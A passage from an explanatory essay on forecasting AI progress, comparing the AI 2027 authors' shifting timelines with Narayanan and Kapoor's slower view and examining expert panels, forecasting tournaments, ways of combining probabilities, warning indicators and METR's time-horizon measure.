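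They found more common ground in policy. Neither camp would let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and neither would rely on training alone to make AI behave as people intend. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. They also agree that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor could support this monitoring without expecting an intelligence explosion, since it takes little effort and would matter a great deal if they were wrong.

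The two camps agreed much less about dates than it seemed. Both expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* camp agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033, and that of Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The camps had very different reasons for their similar 2029 forecasts, and a two-year shift in the fast forecast was enough to separate them.

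Several of the shared forecasts soon looked too cautious. The statement predicted that AI systems in early 2029 would still not be able to discover new science independently. Within a year, AI had proved mathematical theorems that people had been trying to prove for decades. Nobody who took the prediction at face value in 2025 would have expected those proofs by the end of 2026. A strict reader might say that this was neither independent nor science, because mathematical proofs can be checked and people still chose many of the problems and verified the results. The failed research papers support that reading.

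The camps had also agreed that AI would be unable to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues sharply criticised the report because Google had published neither the code nor the thousands of lines of instructions, but they still counted it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. The agreement between the two camps had made these forecasts seem more reliable than they were.

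### How have the fast forecasters changed their minds?

The *AI 2027* authors pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Their reports date different milestones, and three of these need definitions:

- An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research. A company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
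- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to strong AGI.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
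| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors of the update expect it in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Events and a better model had led them to expect slower progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By then, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought its forecast date for automated coding forward by more than a year.

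In August, for example, they estimated the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

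The current uplift is very uncertain. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected the most help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 makes the initial gain 25 times smaller (0.04 instead of 1) but delays the result by only about two years. Increasing the doubling time from five months to ten delays it by almost as much. As with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, the starting point matters much less than the assumption that the trend will continue.

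Two other methods, based on company revenue and on METR's time horizons, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the forecasters had chosen the parameters for all three methods themselves, and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views.

Three months later they changed their forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This speedup came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in August even the most aggressive version of their model had put its probability below 4%. They now forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher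 will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they call for a pause.

A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is more impressive than it sounds. If research worked like the 100-day project, AI would already have removed about 41 of the 100 days. The joint statement had predicted acceleration before full automation, but nothing dramatic.

The evidence for the factor is much weaker than the forecast built on it suggests. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. Attributing 80% of that acceleration to AI in the same way gives a range from about 1.2 to 2.4, and the 80% is also a guess. At the low end, there would be little reason to abandon the August forecast. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.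 This agreement is only weak support, because most of these methods depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on what Anthropic reports about its own work. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they asked readers to point out mistakes.

Still, evidence from outside their model supports the direction of the change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that most people, himself included, had expected slower progress. Only AI company leaders had been mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This counts in favour of the fast forecasters on capabilities, but it does not show that automated research will accelerate progress much further.

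### How has the slow camp changed?

Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates and have not changed them, but they now pay far more attention to self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something breaks with past patterns, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said people should take that possibility seriously, although he was not very worried about it, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

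His case rests on the difference between what an AI system can do and what it does reliably. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it must get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which means a tenth as many errors. The agent may look almost finished in a demonstration and still be useless to a company that cannot easily check its work. A less reliable agent is already useful where people can easily check the work, as with much computer code.

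Even a very reliable agent would have to fit into an organisation. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan compared this with the electrification of factories, which required organisational changes. The need for such changes is a strong reason to doubt that most offices will change within a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI companies will, because their engineers can test new code immediately and rebuild their own procedures around the agents.

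On 10 November 2026, the same day that the AI Futures Project published its new dates, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One of the lab's four lines of research will measure progress towards AI self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit the speed of change. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone redesigns them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

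The camps therefore disagree about the near future much more clearly than they did at the workshop. In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor could not find a strong disagreement about the next few years. The fast camp now expects companies to be able to replace their best researchers with AI in 2027. If that year passes without a deliberate slowdown or anything like a Superhuman AI Researcher, the latest fast forecast will have failed. The slow forecast is harder to test that soon, because capabilities could advance very quickly without changing most workplaces. But Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

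## Can expert panels and tournaments settle the difference?

Some researchers have tried to settle disputes like the one over AI with more people and stricter rules than a two-day workshop allows. The oldest procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s and used for their 1964 forecast. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the median answer and the range of the middle half of the answers, and ask anyone outside that range to give reasons or reconsider. The answers usually move closer together after a few rounds.

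Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from dominating the panel. But the feedback pulls people towards the middle even when nobody has made a good argument, because defending an unusual answer takes more work than abandoning it. A narrow range in the last round may mean that the panel has learned something, or only that the dissenters have given up. This is a serious weakness in a dispute between futurists and specialists, since the futurist usually starts at the edge of the range. More recent projects pay people for accurate forecasts and publish how far apart the forecasters remain.

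### Did experts and superforecasters persuade each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, a year before its smaller adversarial collaboration. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams. Superforecasters and experts were in separate teams at first and in mixed teams later. Finally, participants read another team's arguments.

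It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy on questions about the year 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that for long-range questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Reciprocal scoring makes sense if the group tends towards the truth, because the best way to predict its answer is then to think hard about the question. But it does not reward someone who correctly believes that nearly everyone else is wrong, and many futurists see themselves in that position.

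Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

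They also differed about dates. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour test designed to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming interview problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' estimates rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered the question, so one or two people could have produced the whole increase, and the figures are weak evidence that discussion affects generalists and specialists differently.

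Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of extinction very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect who signed up.

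Some of the forecasts were also less reliable than they look. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Their median was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date can't have a lower probability, and some of them must have contradicted themselves. The answers of people without practice varied even more, depending on the wording. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who either had settled views or were used to probabilities.

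### Whose short-range forecasts were better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had been almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

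Both groups were much too cautious in their AI forecasts, and the superforecasters were more cautious than the other group. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
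| Gold-level performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These figures can be used to calculate how far each result should shift confidence between the groups. Someone who trusted both equally before the Olympiad result should now favour the experts on this kind of question by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but that counts the same surprise several times, because all four results came from the rapid improvement of language models.

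Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists in both fields expected more of their technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A government that reads only the overall result would miss these large, opposite differences and conclude that it does not matter which group it asks.

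Neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. These results count against both groups but give futurists little support, because the formulas succeeded partly on questions about rare events that did not occur and quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend formula.

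The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to believe, but so far it hasn't. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about the rest of the century than those who did badly. Many more questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI experts at 9%.

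### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel?

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and participants have not updated their forecasts since. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers at policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the research on superforecasters, are among the study's authors.

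For most quantities, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. When asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave a central estimate of 18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024, and the median expert was 75% sure that the figure would be at least 9%. These ranges let the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Across all such questions, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so a method that resolved every disagreement on the panel would still leave about half of the variation.

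Murphy and colleagues also found that an expert's field hardly predicts their forecast. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. Experts on this panel disagreed within every profession, although people often describe the dispute over AI as one between sceptical economists and excited engineers. The panel differed more clearly from the heads of AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected it later.

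In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

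The words "if it happens" are easy to lose in a headline. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it would then come by 2050, gives only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% to AGI by 2050. To find the year by which such an expert thinks AGI is 50% likely outright, one has to go to the point where the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so that point lies at about 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

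This survey can't show whether the panel's AGI dates have moved, because panelists had not been asked for them before. They had previously rated AI's expected impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Most individuals changed their rating by less than one point.

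### How did a forecast of votes become a forecast of progress?

The first LEAP survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. The experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Their average estimates were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as the chances the average expert gave each scenario of occurring.

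That is a different quantity. Suppose that an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway, since people often disagree about what they have seen. Her best estimate of the vote is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

She would correctly answer 27% on the survey while believing 10% herself. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and give the same answer, because he expects about a quarter of his colleagues to overestimate it. Nobody can convert the votes back into probabilities of progress without knowing what each expert thought of the others.

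Readers spotted the mistake soon after publication in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report within weeks. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction cannot repair the data, because at least one superforecaster said he had read the question as one about probability. He was probably not the only one, so the 23% likely mixes answers to two different questions.

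The institute had a good reason for asking about votes. It wants to score its panellists, and in 2030 it can count votes but can't objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". It could have asked for the plain probability as well, though that would have made the survey longer. One of the researchers also replied, fairly, that several pieces of evidence support each of the report's main findings. But the question about votes was one of the few about AI as a whole, so it was the most likely to be quoted.

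The scenarios have a further problem. Even the slow one includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less than that had no scenario to choose and would have had to treat "slow" as the nearest match. (Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complained about the reporting of a later survey too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post left out the nuance in the full report.)

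### How have the panel's forecasts compared with events?

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved 3, which makes the result less dramatic. Still, the experts had underestimated AI, only months after the tournament's results showed that they had done so before.

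In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved questions as Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated between 18 August and 15 September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving another by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

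AI solved one of the six open Millennium Prize problems within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The company had started the system on all six problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," an OpenAI researcher said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

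Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many regarded as the most important open question in mathematics. He had worked on it for months with Anthropic's model Claude, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Other forecasters were surprised as well. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035.

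We can estimate how much the timing should have surprised the panel, although a 60% forecast over fifteen years is not wrong just because the event happened early. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. For an expert who gave 81% it would be about 10%, and for one who gave 30% about 2%. Most experts probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, so they would have given the first year even less. The result is therefore evidence against the forecasts of almost the whole panel, including most of the optimists, and in favour of the people who expected AI to improve fastest.

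All of these surprises came from tests with definite answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They show that panels of experts and superforecasters have raised their forecasts of such capabilities too slowly. They are much weaker evidence that the panel's forecasts of diffusion are also too low, such as its forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of working hours in 2030.

Sometimes an important event also falls just outside the question. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already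 released the models. Someone reading only the scores would not know that something close to what the question asked about had happened within days.

AI systems may soon do part of this work. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In a contest that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the margin was not statistically significant. A government could now get answers to thousands of questions a day instead of a few dozen a year. But these contests use questions that resolve soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far the success will carry over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some other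 event occurred. Forecasts about 2050 still have the same problem as before, because nobody can yet check whether a machine is good at them.

### How should a government combine forecasts of 80% and 5%?

Suppose that one adviser gives a dangerous AI capability an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and another gives it 5%. If the government needs a single number, the obvious choice is the plain average, 42.5%. The main alternative works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 4 for the first adviser and 1/19 for the second. Their geometric mean is

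√(4 × 1/19) = 0.46

Turning this back into a probability gives 0.46/1.46, or 31%.

The plain average is right if the government thinks one adviser understands the matter and the other doesn't, but has no idea which. The true figure is then equally likely to be 80% or 5%. This fits the dispute between futurists and specialists fairly well, since each side has a different account of how technology develops. Averages are also suited to questions with several possible answers. If each panellist's probabilities for three scenarios add up to 100%, so do the averages, but the medians may not. Murphy and colleagues use averages for their scenario questions for this reason.

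The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both advisers are competent, share a general view of the matter and differ because each has weighed the evidence a little differently. Conveniently, it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose both advisers accept a finding that triples the odds. The first goes from 80% to 92% and the second from 5% to 14%. Combining their new forecasts gives 58%, and so does tripling the odds of their old combined forecast of 31%.

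With plain averages, the result depends on whether the government averages the forecasts before or after updating on the finding. Averaging the two new forecasts gives 53%, but tripling the odds of the old average gives 69%. The 69% is correct if one adviser is right and the government doesn't know which, because the finding is also evidence about the advisers. The first adviser had thought such a finding much more likely, so the government should now put about 70% of its trust in that adviser instead of half. A government that keeps using equal weights, however often one side turns out to be right, ignores the most useful thing it could learn from a tournament.

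The geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who is extremely confident. If the second adviser had said 0.01% instead of 5%, the average would have fallen only from 42.5% to 40%, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 31% to 2%. This is appropriate if the adviser has an excellent reason, such as a proof that the thing is impossible, but dangerous if the figure reflects only inexperience with small probabilities, as with the people who put the risk of extinction at one in 15 million.

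Neither rule can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts, though sometimes the right answer lies there. If two advisers started at 50% and each reached 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, through entirely separate evidence, their combined odds would be 16 to 1, or about 94%. AI experts read the same papers and benchmark results, so their agreement rarely justifies such a large increase.

Many panels avoid the choice by reporting the median, which a few extreme answers cannot distort. But a median can hide a split between two camps. If six members of an eleven-person panel say 5% and five say 80%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 80%, the median jumps to 80%, while the average rises only from 39% to 46%. On the Millennium question, the panel's median was 60%, but a quarter of its members thought success very likely and another quarter thought it unlikely. Publishing the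 whole spread, as Murphy and colleagues do, reveals such splits and takes almost no extra effort.

Who is on a panel can matter more than the formula for combining the panelists' forecasts. In the contest Wilson describes, the ten best AI forecasters together almost matched the professionals, scoring −0.26 against them, where zero is a tie. A team of all 274 AI forecasters scored −12.08. Adding opinions improves a forecast only if they contain information the others lack.

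For many decisions the government doesn't have to choose a rule. If a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 5%, as in the earlier example of a harm twenty times as bad as a false alarm, both 31% and 42.5% justify one. The choice matters only when the threshold for acting lies between the two numbers.

Panels can also help by asking what would follow if one side were right. The LEAP survey of June 2026 did this for the risk that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Someone who considers rapid progress 30% likely, and for simplicity treats everything else as slow, would put the risk at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone who considers it 70% likely would put the risk at 7.6%. People who strongly disagree about the speed of AI progress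 could therefore have estimates of this risk that differ by less than a factor of two, provided they accept the panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress.

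## What should be watched to tell the two forecasts apart?

Suppose that a reader gives the fast view of AI a 30% chance of being right and the slow view 70%. Then something happens that was 80% likely on the fast view and 20% likely on the slow one. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the confidence in each view by how likely the event was on that view. The new confidence in the fast view is its share of the total:

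0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

If the event had been 80% likely on both views, the reader's confidence would have stayed at 30%, however dramatic the news. So an indicator is useful only if its probability differs between the two views. The table gives more invented cases for the same reader.

| Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Confidence in the fast view if it happens | If it doesn't |
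|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

When both sides expect an event, as in the third row, the reader learns little if it happens and much more if it doesn't. Neither side expects the event in the last row, but it is ten times more likely on the fast view, so seeing it would come close to settling which forecast is right. However, the reader has only about a 7% chance of ever seeing it.

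Measurement errors weaken all of these results. If the instrument is wrong one time in five, a report that the first event has happened raises the reader's confidence to only 48%.

### How did the National Research Council propose to find warning signs?

In *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the National Research Council, which advises the US government, designed a forecasting system that would run continuously. According to the report, most forecasters gather data for a short period and then stop, so they miss whatever emerges afterwards.

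Analysts would start from a possible disruption and work backwards to what would have to happen first, a method called backcasting. This gives them signposts to look for, quantities to measure and tipping points at which change would start to accelerate. To anticipate a switch away from petrol cars, for instance, they would work out how far petrol prices and battery performance would have to rise, and then track both. They would compare each new piece of evidence, or signal, with this list and revise the forecast.

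The committee wanted both experts and the public to contribute. Experts are better at judging how much a new signal matters, but they can miss developments in neighbouring fields, and some research suggests that they forecast no better than a crowd. The committee also wanted analysts to pay special attention to unlikely outcomes, which ordinary methods tend to ignore. The National Research Council recommended raising an alert on weak evidence if the possible impact is large, but waiting for strong evidence if it is small. The earlier formula for false alarms and missed dangers follows the same reasoning.

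The committee then evaluated Signtific, a real platform being developed with two US defence bodies. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) calls its outputs "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies. The committee had hoped to learn whether younger researchers and entrepreneurs would make different forecasts from established experts, but the data were not detailed enough to tell. Nobody had recorded the region or culture each contribution came from, although the committee's first report had listed such details as essential. The outputs also contained too few signals and signposts for tracking a technology. Getting people to name events that someone could later observe is much harder than collecting their opinions about the future on an open website.

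The committee held a workshop instead of evaluating Signtific. Participants advised starting from vivid stories about possible futures, arguing that officials act on stories. Before September 2001, both intelligence analysts and the novelist Tom Clancy had imagined terrorists using airliners as weapons, but nobody was watching for the signs, such as flight students who wanted to learn to take off but not to land.

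Participants also thought that the exact timing of a disruption wasn't critical. That is sensible when preparing for a surprise attack, but futurists and specialists disagree mainly about timing. A vivid story also draws attention to frightening events, which may be equally likely under both forecasts. To apply the design to this dispute, analysts would have to ask each side when it expects each signpost, and keep only those the two sides expect at different times.

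### Which milestones do many paths need?

Cremer and Whittlestone look for warnings in the order in which abilities develop. In *Artificial Canaries* (2024), which first appeared in 2021, they propose a method named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. It has three steps:

1. Experts list milestones on the way to some major event. The organisers ask only about what each expert knows. Machine-learning researchers describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
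2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that offer the only way to something important. These are the canaries.

They tried this on AI that performs as well as an average adult in economically relevant tasks. The milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. One canary on their map is the ability to separate an input into distinct, reusable parts. Arrows lead from it to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the next canary, because a system that can store and reuse knowledge could learn continually and revise old interpretations. The last is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene,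 such as number or intention. This ability depends on handling abstract concepts and leads to reasoning about causes.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and present the map only as an illustration, so scoring it as a forecast would be unfair. But later events reveal a difficulty with the method. AI now proves major theorems, which requires mathematical reasoning. Either AI systems first learned to separate their inputs in the way the map requires, or they reached mathematics by another route and the arrow was wrong. It is hard to tell which, because separating inputs concerns how a system represents information internally, which ordinary test scores don't reveal. Observers need to agree on a test for a canary before they can use it as a warning.

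Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that some milestones may lead to the next ones so quickly that the warning comes too late, and that a good map could speed up the research it is meant to monitor. They still prefer an imperfect map to each scholar's private guess, and would rather watch too many canaries than miss one.

The method would suit the dispute over AI better if each camp drew its own map. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably draw an arrow to strong AGI from learning through real use, because they doubt that a company can develop strong AGI in the laboratory. The AI Futures Project would leave that arrow out. Any arrow that only one camp draws is worth watching, because if AI reached the later milestone without the earlier one, the camp that drew the arrow would have been wrong.

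### How much can METR's time horizon show?

The time horizon is probably the most closely watched measure of AI progress. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed, or an estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

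A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the agent is usually several times faster. It won't necessarily succeed at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be faster than they are.

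In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. The record was then about 5 hours. By early March METR had measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 hours, close to the previous record, to 66 hours, well above what she had expected by December.

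The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, as Understanding AI explains, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. When models solve nearly every task, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

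The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but it wouldn't change the doubling time. An error of that size would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about five months if horizons double every four months, as they have recently.

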